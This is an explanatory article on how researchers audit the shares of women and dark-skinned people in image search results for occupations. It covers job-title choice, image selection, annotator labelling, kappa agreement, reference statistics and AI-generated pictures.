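# Measuring gender and skin tone in image search results for occupations

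## What an image search audit measures

In an image search audit, researchers type job titles such as "CEO" or "nurse" into an image search engine, save the resulting pictures, and estimate what share of the people in them are women or have darker skin. Most then compare that share with official statistics on who does the job. Researchers test the search engine systematically from outside because search companies do not publish how they rank images. Most of this work uses Google Images and US employment figures.

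In the best-known example, University of Washington researchers reported in 2015 that women made up 11% of the people in the top 100 Google image results for "CEO" in July 2013. Women made up 27% of US chief executives in 2012, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). The gap was larger for authors (25% women in the images, 56% in the job) and went in the opposite direction for telemarketers (64% in the images, 50% in the job).

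CEO is an extreme case, though. For nearly half of the 45 jobs in the study, the two numbers were within five percentage points of each other. Matthew Kay, one of the researchers, told the university he was "surprised at how good the image search results were".

The CEO figures have also changed as people repeated them. *Fairness in Image Search* (2023) gives 11% and 27%. *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (Celis and Keswani, 2019) gives 10% and 28% and credits the 2015 study. Those numbers almost certainly come from a later Pew Research Center audit, *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* (Lam, Wojcik and colleagues, 2018), which found 10% women in the results for "chief executive" and compared this with 28% in BLS data for 2017. The one-point differences hardly matter, but the Pew team searched five years later, used a different phrase, and labelled the people with an algorithm,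 whereas the 2015 study used human labellers.

### Where the research began

In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), Kay, Matuszek and Munson raised a concern that came from research on television. Cultivation theory holds that what the media show, and how often, shapes what viewers believe about the world. If few pictures of chief executives show women, people may think that few chief executives are women, and some may rule the job out for themselves. The subject was in the news because the photo agency Getty Images and the foundation LeanIn.org had just announced a collection of stock photos meant to improve how working women appear. Few people had measured how the big search engines portrayed men and women.

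Kay and colleagues pointed out that a search engine can give skewed results even if its designers are not prejudiced, because an accurate index of skewed pictures on the web will also be skewed. An audit measures only the search results, so it cannot by itself separate the effect of the ranking algorithm from the effect of the available pictures. The researchers left open how much each contributes.

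The study's main result was milder than the CEO figure suggests. In a job where half the workers are women, about 45% of the images would be expected to show women (95% confidence interval 39% to 48%). The study also found some evidence of stereotype exaggeration, meaning that the images for a job were more skewed toward its majority gender than its workforce was. In an experiment, manipulated search results accounted for about 7% of viewers' later estimates of how many women do a job.

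### From job title to gap

To produce a comparison like "11% against 27%", auditors choose a job title, run a search, decide which images to keep, label the people in them, calculate a share, choose a reference, and state the gap. Each step can change the result.

Official lists often name occupations in ways that few people would type into a search engine. Kay and colleagues changed the BLS category "Police and sheriff's patrol officers" to "police officer", and kept a category that needed rewording only if all three of them agreed on the search term. Lam and colleagues searched for "eligibility interviewers, government programs" and got pictures from the few specialised websites that use the phrase. When a search term matches the official category poorly, the images and the statistics describe different groups of workers.

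The wording of a search affects the results even when the meaning stays the same. According to a University of Washington account of a follow-up study by Feng and Shah, *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?*, a plain search for "CEO" by 2022 returned a share of women that matched the official figures, but adding "United States" lowered the share again. The study also found different shares for "CEO" and "chief executive officer", though the difference shrank as more results were counted. Results also depend on place and date. In *Perceptions in Pixels*, Gleason, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) describe their audit as accurate for a set of queries from one location at one time, and the same limit applies to the other audits.

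Auditors then have to decide which images count. Of the 239 job titles Lam and colleagues started with, only 106 returned mostly images of people doing the job. Searches for "physical therapist" mostly returned patients. Kay and colleagues cut their list from 96 jobs to 45, dropping "dishwasher" because it returned machines and "hairdresser" because they could not tell from the labels which person was the hairdresser. An audit that keeps the images of patients measures the gender of patients, but dropping the whole job limits the average to jobs that are easy to recognize in photos. Kay and colleagues checked whether dropping jobs had skewed their sample and found no evidence that the gender mix of their 45 jobs differed from that of all 535 occupations in the BLS data.

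Labelling the people in the images also introduces errors. Lam and colleagues' algorithm was right for 95% of the faces in its test set, but for only 88% of a random sample of real search results. Human labellers make errors too. Most of the "firefighter" images in 2013 were dark silhouettes in uniform, and some labellers marked them as male although the gender was ambiguous.

A group's share of the results depends on what researchers count and how many results they include. Lam and colleagues counted each person, so a photo of eight men would add eight to the count, while Kay and colleagues counted images, so the same photo would add one. Kay and colleagues took the first 100 images, Feng and Shah took 200, and Gleason and colleagues took 15 because viewers concentrate on the first rows. The cutoff matters because women tend to appear later in the results. In the Pew audit, the first man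 appeared at position 2.0 on average and the first woman at 3.7.

The choice of reference can reverse a finding. The Pew images of chief executives show 10% women, which is 18 points below women's 28% share of all US chief executives. But Lam and colleagues mention in a footnote that women ran only 4.8% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest US firms by revenue. The share of women in the images is about twice that figure. Which comparison is right depends on whom a person typing "chief executive" has in mind, which no statistic can settle.

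The last step is to calculate the representation gap, usually the difference in percentage points between a group's share of the images and its share of the occupation. The same shares can also be compared as a ratio, which can leave a very different impression. Pew found that women made up 9% of the people in images for "plumber" but 2% of plumbers. A gap of seven points sounds small, but the share in the images is more than four times the real one. Averages also hide differences between jobs. Across the 105 jobs in Pew's final sample, women were underrepresented by six points on average but overrepresented in 42% of the jobs.

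### Two things called ground truth

Researchers in this field use the phrase "ground truth", meaning a value they treat as correct, for two quite different things.

"Ground truth" has two meanings in these studies: the label on an image, and the official share of women, or of Black people, in a job. Feng and Shah use it both ways in the same paper. They hired people to label the gender in each picture and used those labels as the ground truth for testing five commercial and open-source gender detection tools. They also use the phrase for the official figures when they measure how far the search results depart from the real gender mix. Celis and Keswani use it for the official figures on women and Black workers. Kay and colleagues kept the two apart, calling the BLS figures a "gold standard" and the human labels "ground truth data".

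Using "ground truth" for both the image labels and the official statistics is confusing, because a reported "difference from ground truth" may then describe a bad classifier or a skewed search engine. An error in the image labels changes the 11%, while an error in the official statistics changes the 27%. The terms "image label" and "workforce reference" are clearer. Neither is strictly the truth, since the label records what somebody saw in a photo and the BLS figure is a survey estimate.

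### Perceived gender, skin tone and race

Image labels come in three kinds that people easily run together.

Perceived gender is the gender a viewer reads from a picture. It may differ from the person's own identity, as Lam and colleagues warn about their algorithm, which classified people only as male or female. Gleason and colleagues reflected this distinction in their answer options, which were feminine presenting, masculine presenting, non-binary presenting and unsure. Celis and Keswani argue that appearance is the right thing to measure here, because a page of male-looking CEOs does not counter the stereotype, however the people in it identify. That seems right for the effect on viewers, but the workforce reference classifies workers as men or women without using photos of them, so the comparison sets appearance against an official record. The two match for most people, which makes the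 reference usable for gender.

Skin tone is how light or dark a person's skin looks in the picture, so it depends on lighting and camera settings as well as on the person. Annotators record it on a scale of six or ten steps.

Race is a social category that skin tone does not determine, and official statistics record it in groups such as Black or Asian. Two people who both call themselves Black can differ a great deal in skin tone, and a person with dark skin may be South Asian or Latino. The BLS publishes the share of Black workers in a job but has no figures for skin tone. Celis and Keswani compared the share of dark-skinned people in the images with the share of Black workers in each job. This comparison can show whether the two shares rise together, but it cannot give a gap in percentage points because they measure different things. Gleason and colleagues found no population baseline for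 skin tone, so they used the midpoint of their ten-step scale.

A third team, Metaxa, Gan and colleagues (2021), measured race in both the images and the workforce. In *An Image of Society*, they estimated that people of colour make up 16% of those in the images for an occupation where they are 22% of the workers. The image figure still measures race as it looks to a viewer.

### Annotators, majority labels and kappa

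Annotators look at the pictures and assign the labels. Most audits hire them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Feng and Shah paid 50 cents for every 50 images.

Because one person's reading of a photo is not very reliable, researchers commonly ask three people about each picture and keep the answer that at least two of them gave, called the majority label. Three annotators choosing between two options always produce a majority, but with more options they can each give a different answer, and the picture is then left out of the count. Celis and Keswani offered six skin types, and only about 40% of their images got a majority label. When they grouped the same answers into "fair" and "dark", about 62% did.

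To report how well annotators agree, researchers use a statistic called kappa. Simple percentage agreement flatters them, because two people who guess will also agree some of the time. Kappa takes out the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pictures on which the annotators agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives an example in which two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal. They agree on 17, or 85%. Given how often each says "abnormal", they would agree on 52% by chance, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.69.

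Chance agreement is higher when one gender dominates the pictures, as it often does in results for jobs. Suppose two annotators label the same 100 pictures, each labels 50 as women, and they agree on 90. Chance would give 50% agreement, so kappa is 0.80. Now suppose the results look like those for "CEO", so that each annotator labels only 10 pictures as women, and they still agree on 90. Chance would give 82% agreement (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and kappa falls to 0.44. The lower figure reflects a real problem, because the second annotator agrees with only 5 of the first annotator's 10 "woman" labels.

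With more than two annotators, researchers usually average kappa over all pairs of annotators. Celis and Keswani report a mean kappa of 0.58 for their labels. Gleason and colleagues report 0.81 to 0.85 for perceived gender and only 0.44 to 0.52 for perceived skin tone, using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements on the scale more than small ones.

Kappa measures agreement on individual pictures, while an audit reports the share of pictures showing each group. In the CEO-like example, both annotators find 10% women but disagree about which pictures show them, so kappa can be low even when the share is stable. Perfect agreement on a wrong label is a worse problem. If three annotators all label a silhouette in a helmet as a man and the firefighter is a woman, the reported share of women is too low and kappa doesn't reveal the error.

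## Choosing the job titles, images and people to count

The choices auditors make before annotation begins can remove a whole job or a third of the images, while a wrong label affects only one image. These choices are hard to spot in the final percentage.

### Turning official job categories into searches

The BLS names its occupations for statistical tables, so auditors have to rewrite or discard many of the names. Kay and colleagues removed categories that join several jobs, such as "Musicians, singers, and related workers", because no single search covers them. They removed names with no obvious search term, such as "Miscellaneous media and communication workers". They also removed jobs that people usually call by a gendered word, such as "tailor" and "seamstress", because the search term would largely determine who appears in the pictures. That left 96 occupations with both a BLS entry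 and a search term.

Lam and colleagues split joint categories instead of dropping them, so "models and demonstrators" became two searches. This keeps more jobs, but the BLS gives one share of women for the whole category, so if the share differs between models and demonstrators, at least one comparison uses the wrong number. Lam and colleagues left out occupations with fewer than 100,000 US workers and those without a published share of women, such as credit analysts. Audits of this kind can't cover small professions, because the BLS withholds percentages for occupations with fewer than 50,000 workers, according to *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), which describes a dataset of AI-generated pictures.

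To remove jargon, Lam and colleagues used Google Trends, which compares how often people search for different phrases. They dropped every job title that people searched for less often than "childcare worker". They chose that benchmark by hand after looking at how popular various titles were, and a different benchmark would have produced a different list.

In *Female Librarians and Male Computer Programmers?*, Singh, Chayko and colleagues (2020) studied only four jobs: librarian, nurse, computer programmer and civil engineer. They chose these because each is strongly segregated by gender, and they wanted to know whether different websites reinforce or weaken strong stereotypes. The results are weak evidence about ordinary jobs, though, because if nearly everyone in a job is a woman, the images can overstate women's share only slightly but can understate it by a lot.

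All of these lists start from the workforce, not from what people search for. Gleason and colleagues collected 54,070 different image searches that 643 US residents made in late 2020. Fewer than 5% were open-ended searches for people, which return pictures of people but don't name a particular person or specify a gender or race. Fashion made up over 30% of these. Job titles are therefore a tiny part of real image searches, and researchers use them mainly because they can compare the results with official figures.

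### Searches that show the wrong people

Kay and colleagues downloaded the top 100 Google images for each of their 96 terms between 26 and 29 July 2013. Three Mechanical Turk workers labelled each image. They recorded whether it showed no people, one person or several, and whether those people were women, men, children or of unknown gender. The researchers then dropped 51 of the 96 terms.

The researchers dropped "dishwasher" because it returned images of machines, and "baker" because it returned many people with the surname Baker, whose gender may be clear but is irrelevant to the occupation. "Baker" and "firefighter" also failed a rule that at least 80% of a term's images must have a majority label (firefighter reached 64%). They dropped other terms, including "hairdresser", because few of their images showed only one gender or because most showed workers together with clients or patients.

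Kay and colleagues considered asking annotators which person in an image was the hairdresser, but decided against it. If a photo shows a man and a woman standing in a salon and neither is holding scissors, an annotator will probably pick the woman, because most hairdressers are women. The audit would then count a female hairdresser when it had recorded only the annotator's stereotype. Because most annotators share that stereotype, these errors don't cancel out, and they make the images look more stereotyped than they are. Dropping the job avoids the problem but leaves the audit with no result for hairdressers.

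Later audits still had this problem to some extent. Celis and Keswani asked annotators to label the "primary person" in each picture, which also requires a guess when two people are equally prominent. Annotators who knew the search term may have been influenced by it. They could also answer "Not applicable" or "Cannot determine", which would have avoided some of these guesses.

Lam and colleagues judged whole searches instead of individual people. They reviewed the images for all 239 job titles and kept a title only if more than half of its images showed nobody except people doing the job. Here is how the titles fell out:

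| Verdict | Share of titles | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 44% | |
| Mostly no face, or the wrong people | 31% | "physical therapist" shows patients |
| Mostly workers mixed with others | 23% | "preschool teacher" shows the children too |
| Unclear or several meanings | 2% | "taxi driver" is also a film |

A search can pass the "more than half" rule and still include many people who don't do the job. Suppose a search for some trade returns 100 images, of which 60 show a lone worker and 40 show a worker with a customer. The search passes, and the algorithm labels all 140 faces. If 5% of the workers and 60% of the customers are women, the algorithm counts 29 women, or 21% of the faces, although only 5% of the pictured workers are women. Some of the women in the Pew results for "plumber" may be customers, which would make the results look more balanced than the pictures of plumbers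 are. The published figures can't be used to check this.

Even a picture of one person may not show a worker. Kay and colleagues noticed many sexualised pictures of women who almost certainly did not do the job, and named this the "sexy construction worker problem". Counting these pictures raises the share of women for "construction worker". An auditor who wants to know what viewers see should probably count them, but then a rise in the share of women is not necessarily an improvement.

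### Whether the dropped jobs differ

An audit that drops more than half its jobs could end up with an unrepresentative selection. Kay and colleagues tested for this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two whole distributions instead of two averages. The test statistic, D, is the largest difference, at any percentage *x*, between the fraction of the 45 kept jobs that have at most *x*% women and the fraction of all 535 BLS occupations that do.

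For gender, D was 0.0997, so the two fractions differed by at most about ten percentage points. The p-value was 0.765, so 45 jobs drawn at random would differ from the full list by at least this much about three times in four. In similar tests, the shares of Asian, Black and Hispanic workers did not differ significantly either, with D between 0.09 and 0.14.

The size of D is more reassuring than the p-value. With only 45 jobs, the standard formula puts the 5% significance threshold at about 0.21, so a selection's cumulative distribution could be off by 20 percentage points at some point and still pass.

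A rougher check is possible for the Pew jobs. Women made up 46% of workers in the jobs that Lam and colleagues analysed, close to the 47.1% that *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* gives for the whole US workforce in 2025, though the years differ. However, large occupations dominate these totals, which can also hide differences that offset each other.

Both checks concern who does the jobs, not how they appear in search results. By design, the dropped jobs are ones where photographers tend to show the worker with somebody else. Physical therapists, preschool teachers, hairdressers and barbers all work on or with other people, and in the first three jobs most workers are women. Search results for such jobs might be more or less skewed than the rest, but we can't tell from the audits, because nobody could say who the worker was in the pictures needed to find out.

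### Women as a share of what

Celis and Keswani kept all 96 of Kay's search terms, including the 51 that Kay had dropped. They collected the top 100 Google images for each term in December 2019 and asked three US-based Mechanical Turk workers to label the gender and skin tone of the primary person in each image. Their results depend heavily on which images are counted in the denominator.

Annotators labelled 35% of the images male and 26% female. The other 39% got neither label. Some of those show no person, some show several equally prominent people or a cartoon, and in others the person's features are hidden. "26% women" is correct as a share of all images, but the figure to compare with a workforce share is women as a share of images with a gender label:

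$$\frac{26}{35 + 26} = 0.426$$

That gives 43%. Someone who compared 26% with women's share of the workforce would report a large shortage of women that comes mostly from pictures with no gender label.

Celis and Keswani themselves report 45% women for 2019, without defining the figure. Rounding can't explain the difference, because the unrounded values behind 35% and 26% could give at most 43.4%. They most likely calculated the share of women separately for each job and then averaged the 96 results, as they do for other measures in the same paper. For example, if one job had 80 labelled images, 20 of them showing women (25%), and another had 20 labelled images, 15 of them showing women (75%), pooling the images would give 35% women. Averaging the two jobs would give 50%. In the real data, the average over jobs would be higher than the pooled share if jobs with fewer labelled images tended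 to have a higher share of women.

Both numbers are correct. The pooled 43% describes all the labelled pictures together, while an average over jobs describes the results page for a typical job. But the job average gives a search like "dishwasher", with perhaps a handful of people in it, the same weight as a search with 90 clear portraits.

The unlabelled images also make women's share uncertain. Suppose about a quarter of them, or 10% of all images, show one main person whose gender the annotators couldn't agree on. Women's share would be 26 out of 71, or 37%, if all of those people were men, and 36 out of 71, or 51%, if they were all women. The true share would almost certainly be well inside that range, but the range is wider than many of the gaps that audits report.

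Celis and Keswani write that Kay and colleagues collected the top 400 images per job in 2013–14 and had 10% of them labelled. Kay's own paper reports collecting the top 100 in July 2013, with three labels for every image. Kay's paper is the more reliable source for the 2015 results. Celis and Keswani link to data that Kay's team put online, which may contain more than the paper used.

### Several people in one picture

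Group photos force auditors to choose a unit. Consider a made-up results page with four images, in this order: a man, a team of two men and one woman, a woman, and another woman. The share of women depends on the rule:

| Rule | Share of women |
|---|---|
| Count every person, as Lam and colleagues did | 50% |
| Count only images that show one gender, roughly as Kay and colleagues did | 67% |
| Give each image equal weight and divide it among the people in it | 58% |
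| The same, but weight the four positions 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% | 40% |

The same page has a majority of women under two rules and a majority of men under another. The last rule follows Gleason and colleagues' method but uses invented weights. They labelled up to three people per image, gave each person in an image equal weight, and weighted the image by how often users click on results in that position, using click rates that Lu and Jia published in 2014. They counted only people with visible faces and removed near-duplicate images before labelling. Images averaged 3.5 faces in searches about politics and 1.2 in searches about fashion.

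These choices seem to matter less over thousands of searches. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) analysed 657,035 Google images for 3,495 social categories, many of them occupations, and found that the women pictured look younger than the men. The result held after controls for the number of faces per image, for images that appeared in several searches, and for whether the picture was a photo or a digital avatar. About three quarters of the images came from searches that named a gender, such as "female doctor". Because these searches specify the gender, they can be used to compare ages but not to measure the share of women. *Online images amplify gender bias* reports similar checks for a result about gender, including one for the rank of the images. Even when a broad pattern holds under such checks, the percentage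 for a single job can change by ten points.

### Position on the page

Weighting images by position makes sense if the aim is to measure what searchers notice, but it makes the result depend heavily on a few images at the top. An unweighted count of the top 100 is steadier, but it gives the same weight to images near the end, which few people look at.

The Pew finding that the first woman appears at position 3.7 on average, against 2.0 for the first man, looks like evidence that Google ranks women lower. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rarer group will usually appear later even in a random order. If *k* of *N* images show women and the order is random, the expected position of the first one is:

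$$\frac{N+1}{k+1}$$

Suppose half the jobs have 20 women in 100 images and the other half have 60, which averages to the 40% women that Lam and colleagues found overall. Suppose also that each image shows one person. If the images were in random order, the first woman would appear at position 3.2 on average and the first man at 1.9, which is not far from the published figures.

The results for individual jobs are more suggestive. For "head cook", where the images slightly overrepresented women, the first man was in first place and the first woman in fifth, but this could easily happen by chance on a single page. A better test would compare the average positions of all the women and all the men on a page, which would be equal on average in a random order, whatever the share of women. Lam and colleagues write that images of women appear lower on average, but the numbers they give to support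 this are the positions of the first woman and the first man.

### Language, place and date

Many languages have separate words for male and female workers, so researchers translating job titles must choose between them. For their comparison of 18 countries, Lam and colleagues used whichever form speakers use for a person of unknown gender. This was usually the masculine form, but for "nurse" in Italian the translators recommended the feminine. The rule is reasonable, though the grammar of the search term may account for some of the differences between languages. Translation sometimes changes the subject of the images too. The Arabic word for "janitor" returned football goalkeepers in Saudi Arabia, and the German "Barmixer" returned only cocktail shakers.

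The search location needs checking too. Makhortykh, Rohrbach and Sydorova (2025), in *Invisible in Search?*, studied pictures of Holocaust victims, but their procedure would suit a job audit. They searched from 35 simulated locations in local languages, confirmed before each search that their internet address matched the intended location, and cleared the browser after each one to prevent personalisation. The results varied by location. Most job audits use only US searches, which at least matches the US workforce figures.

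*Campaigning through the lens of Google* (2025), an audit of searches before the 2023 Swiss elections, found 38.7% women in the image results in one wave of data collection and 39.1% in the next. An average over many searches can stay steady while individual pages change, so these figures support comparing averages across dates more than comparing results for a single job.

Personalisation may become a bigger concern. Kellett (2026), in *Celebrating 25 years of visual search innovation*, announced a Google Images home page that shows signed-in users a gallery tailored to their interests. The announcement is about the home page, not the results for a search like "CEO", but an audit with a clean browser would miss any tailoring of either.

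### Cartoons and AI-generated pictures

Auditors had to decide how to treat images of artificial people well before image generators became good. Lam and colleagues used Google's "photo" filter to exclude clip art and animations, and Celis and Keswani let annotators mark cartoons as not applicable. Leaving these images out makes labelling easier, but a cartoon of a male doctor presumably affects viewers in much the same way as a photo of one.

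AI-generated pictures are harder to exclude because they look like photos. Digital Trends reported an early case where Google's first image result for a famous singer was an unlabelled AI picture, recognisable by a missing finger. Such clues have become unreliable. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) asked 165 people to tell real portraits from Midjourney ones, using deliberately difficult examples, and they were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Annotators therefore can't be expected to screen out such pictures by eye.

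No audit seems to have measured how many AI-generated pictures appear in image searches for occupations, and the indirect evidence is mixed. *Invisible Relevance Bias* (2023) reports that models which match text to images tend to rank AI-generated pictures above equally relevant real ones, but these were research models, not Google's own system. Search Engine Roundtable's *Is Google Image Search Down Ranking AI Images?* (2025) describes a site owner whose image traffic came from AI pictures and fell sharply in January 2025. The owner guessed that Google had started ranking such pictures lower.

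Google has also tried generating pictures inside AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries it shows with some search results. Kellett announced the feature in July 2026. Some users saw generated pictures in August, but Google called this a small experiment and decided to stop it, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews With AI-Generated Images In The Wild (Test Paused)* (2026). If the feature returns, auditors will have to decide whether a picture that Google generates on the spot counts as a search result.

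Even a small number of AI pictures could change an audit's findings. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI*, Midjourney drew a woman for only 11 of 67 occupations when the prompt gave just the job title. If a search returned 90 real photos split evenly between men and women, plus ten AI pictures that all showed men, the share of women would fall from 50% to 45%. That five-point drop is as large as the average shortfall that Kay and colleagues estimated for evenly split jobs in 2013.

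Whether to count AI-generated pictures depends on the question. An auditor who wants to know what searchers see should include them. The people in them don't exist and so can't hold the job, but the model in a stock photo of a nurse usually isn't a nurse either. An auditor who wants to know whether Google's ranking skews the mix of photos available on the web needs to separate them. The best approach is probably to keep every picture in the main count, flag the AI-generated ones using file metadata and the source website, and report the share of women with and without them. The second figure would still include some AI pictures, since metadata is easy to remove.

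## Labelling perceived gender

After auditors decide which pictures to include, annotators record the gender of the people in them. An annotator can see a person's face, hair, clothes and surroundings, but can't ask the person their gender. *VisoGender* (2023), a benchmark for testing how AI models match pronouns to people in pictures, therefore uses the term "perceived gender presentation" and labels people masculine or feminine instead of male or female.

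### Appearance or identity

An example supports Celis and Keswani's view that audits should label appearance. Suppose the first ten results for "CEO" all look like men, but one shows a woman whom viewers take for a man and another shows a non-binary person. A searcher still sees ten men. If an audit could learn everyone's identity, it would report 80% men, which describes what the searcher sees less well than 100%.

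Comparing perceived gender with the BLS figures can mislead, because the BLS relies on households to report each worker as male or female. If viewers mistake some women for men, even a results page that matched the workforce exactly would seem to show too few women.

If viewers misread the gender of 2% of the people pictured, the measured share of women can't be off by more than two points, far too little to explain the 16-point gap for "CEO" in 2013. *Online images amplify gender bias* also reports that its findings held up on 511,946 pictures of 72,214 celebrities whose self-identified gender was on record. Celebrity photos are usually clear, though, and viewers' mistakes are probably concentrated in jobs where helmets or surgical masks hide the person. Even knowing how everyone pictured identifies wouldn't fix the comparison with the workforce, since many people in stock photos don't do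 the job.

### The question and the options

Kay and colleagues offered their annotators no non-binary option because the BLS figures have only two categories. That is a good reason to use two categories in the final comparison, but auditors can still collect finer labels and merge them later.

Celis and Keswani's annotators also had only two genders to choose from, though they could decline to answer. Gleason and colleagues added a non-binary option.

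The wording of the options matters as well as their number. In *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant* (2024), an audit of image generators, three annotators decided whether each person had masculine or feminine traits. Annotators may all see a short-haired woman in a suit as a woman and still label her "masculine", while the BLS would count her as a woman. Asking about traits assumes less about what a photo can show, but the answers match the BLS categories less well. For comparisons with BLS data, it is probably better to ask whether the person looks like a man or a woman.

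### How often annotators agree

Most studies report good agreement on gender. Besides the audits of search results, the table includes studies of other images. *Measuring Gender Inequalities of German Professions on Wikipedia* (2017) covers the pictures in articles about jobs, and *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) covers captioned web images. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), four specialists labelled AI-generated pictures of five occupations.

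| Study | Pictures | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Gleason and colleagues | Visible faces in everyday searches | 0.81 to 0.85 |
| Celis and Keswani | Google results for 96 jobs | 0.58 (not for gender alone) |
| *Measuring Gender Inequalities of German Professions on Wikipedia* | Wikipedia articles on jobs | 0.75 |
| *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* | Captioned web images | 0.89 |
| *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* | AI-generated workers | 0.82 |

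Celis and Keswani's 0.58 doesn't measure agreement on gender alone, because it is a single figure for a survey that asked about both gender and skin tone. Gleason and colleagues got 0.44 to 0.52 for skin tone, so combining the two questions would plausibly give a figure near 0.58. The figure is also an average over pairs of annotators who shared as few as six pictures. With six pictures split evenly between men and women, a single disagreement would lower a pair's kappa from 1 to 0.67.

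The range of 0.81 to 0.85 is a 95% confidence interval, and it comes from fairly easy pictures, because Gleason and colleagues had workers label only visible faces. In their attention checks, 96% of workers matched the researchers' gender labels, but this doesn't show how people label someone whose back is to the camera.

*Online images amplify gender bias* reports that its three coders agreed unanimously on 91% of images, but gives an agreement score of only 0.48 on Gwet's AC1, a relative of kappa that is less distorted when one category dominates. If three coders choosing between two labels are unanimous 91% of the time, pairs of coders agree about 94% of the time on average, and AC1 can't be lower than 0.88. The two figures presumably describe different sets of labels.

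Annotators' own gender seems to have little effect on their labels. Gleason and colleagues found almost no association between a worker's gender and the labels they chose (Cramér's V was 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1). *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021) reports that two annotators of the same gender disagreed about as much as a man and a woman did. Both tests look for differences between men and women, so neither can detect a stereotype they share.

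### When the job supplies the gender

The "firefighter" silhouettes from 2013 show how a stereotype can affect the labels. Kay and colleagues dropped the job because too few of its images got a majority label, which happened only because the annotators disagreed. If all three had assumed that firefighters are men, the job would have stayed in the study, with every silhouette counted as a man.

An audit is usually meant to find out whether the search engine shows too many men, and the silhouette doesn't show a man. Labelling it "male" would record the annotator's stereotype as a property of the search results. The label is reasonable if the audit is instead meant to measure what a searcher will believe after seeing the page.

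Experiments suggest that people readily guess gender even when they can answer "I don't know". Brielmann, Gaetano and Stolarova (2015), in *Man, You Might Look Like a Woman*, asked 228 students to label drawings of adults with short hair and loose clothes as male, female or "I don't know". The students called most of the figures male and chose "I don't know" only 6% to 8% of the time. When the same figure stood next to a child, the lead of "male" over "female" shrank by 32 percentage points, and by 39 points when the figure was helping the child. In a follow-up, 21 students who saw the scenes with children first were then more likely to call the lone figures female. An annotator who has just labelled thirty pictures of nurses may similarly carry an expectation about gender into the next picture.

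*Converging Evidence of Ubiquitous Male Bias in Human Sex Perception* reports a similar tendency to judge faces and silhouettes of hands as male, which was stronger when people saw the image for only an eighth of a second.

The evidence from photographs is similar, though some of the figures look worse than they are. Much of it comes from COCO, a large collection of everyday photos with captions by crowd workers. *REVISE* (2020), a tool for finding bias in image datasets, found that 77% of COCO images in which the person was tiny or had no detectable face had a male label. But men outnumber women in COCO overall. When annotators for *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* labelled 28,315 people in COCO photos directly, 67% of those given a gender label were men. Guesswork may therefore account for about ten points of the 77%, rather than the 27 points suggested by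 a comparison with an even split.

The same study compared its direct labels with labels that earlier researchers had derived from the captions of 5,413 images. The two sets of labels agreed on 66% of the images and contradicted each other on 1.4%. For the remaining 32%, the direct annotators couldn't settle on one gender, for example because the person was too small or the picture showed both men and women. So caption writers rarely got a visible gender wrong, but they often named one when a single gender wasn't clear from the picture. *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models* (2019) gives examples in which they agreed on a gender anyway, such as a person curled up in bed whom most of them described as a woman.

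Leakage seems to be mainly a problem in unclear pictures. In *The influence of gender stereotypes on gender judgement and impression evaluation*, Li, Fu and Sun (2025) showed 88 students faces next to words such as "bold" or "charming". When the word matched the stereotype for the person's gender, the students judged gender about 12 milliseconds faster, but no more accurately. A job title may be a stronger hint than an adjective, though.

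Even a few of those can matter. Suppose the people pictured match the workforce perfectly, but in 10 of every 100 pictures nobody can tell the person's gender. The measured share of women then depends on what annotators do with those ten:

| Women in the job | Annotators answer "unknown" | Annotators guess the job's majority gender | Annotators always guess "man" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 18% | 18% |
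| 50% | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| 80% | 80% | 82% | 72% |

When a picture is unclear, labellers who guess the person's gender from the job can make search results appear to exaggerate stereotypes when they don't. For example, if a job's pictures show equal numbers of men and women but one in ten is unclear, always guessing "man" for the unclear ones lowers the measured share of women to 45%. Kay and colleagues estimated the same share for evenly split jobs in 2013. Guessing doesn't necessarily explain their finding, because they offered an "unknown" option, discarded images without a majority label and excluded firefighters.

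### Testing for leakage

Hiding the setting is one way to test whether it influences coders' gender labels. *Online images amplify gender bias* used software to crop each face from its picture, with as little background as possible, before the coders saw it. This was mainly to ensure that all three coders judged the same face, but it also removed settings such as a hospital ward or a building site. The results held with and without cropping, which is good evidence that leakage from the setting doesn't drive the average result over thousands of categories. It is weaker evidence about firefighters, because the software can only crop faces it detects, and a silhouette has no visible face.

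Cropping also makes the task harder, which can mislead in the opposite direction. Students working quickly in Li and colleagues' experiment misjudged about 9% of the black-and-white faces. If 10% of the people on a page are women and annotators mislabel one face in ten at random, the measured share of women is 18%. The page would look less stereotyped after cropping even if no annotator had used the setting as a clue. An auditor can allow for this by also cropping a set of large, clear portraits. Any shift in those comes from the cropping, and a bigger shift toward balance in the unclear pictures suggests leakage.

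A cleaner design would show all annotators the same unclear figure, with the title "nurse" for half of them and "surgeon" for the other half. If more people in the "nurse" group answer "woman", the title influenced their answers. Brielmann and colleagues did essentially this with the child. The design would need only about a hundred pictures.

Auditors could also mix in portraits of people whose self-reported gender is known. *How Do We Talk About Other People?* (Otterbacher, Barlas and colleagues, 2019) used 597 such portraits from the Chicago Face Database, in which everyone wears the same grey T-shirt against a white background. Crowd workers described each portrait in ten words or short phrases, and over half of their first answers referred to gender. Portraits like these would show how often annotators misjudge gender from a clear face without occupational cues.

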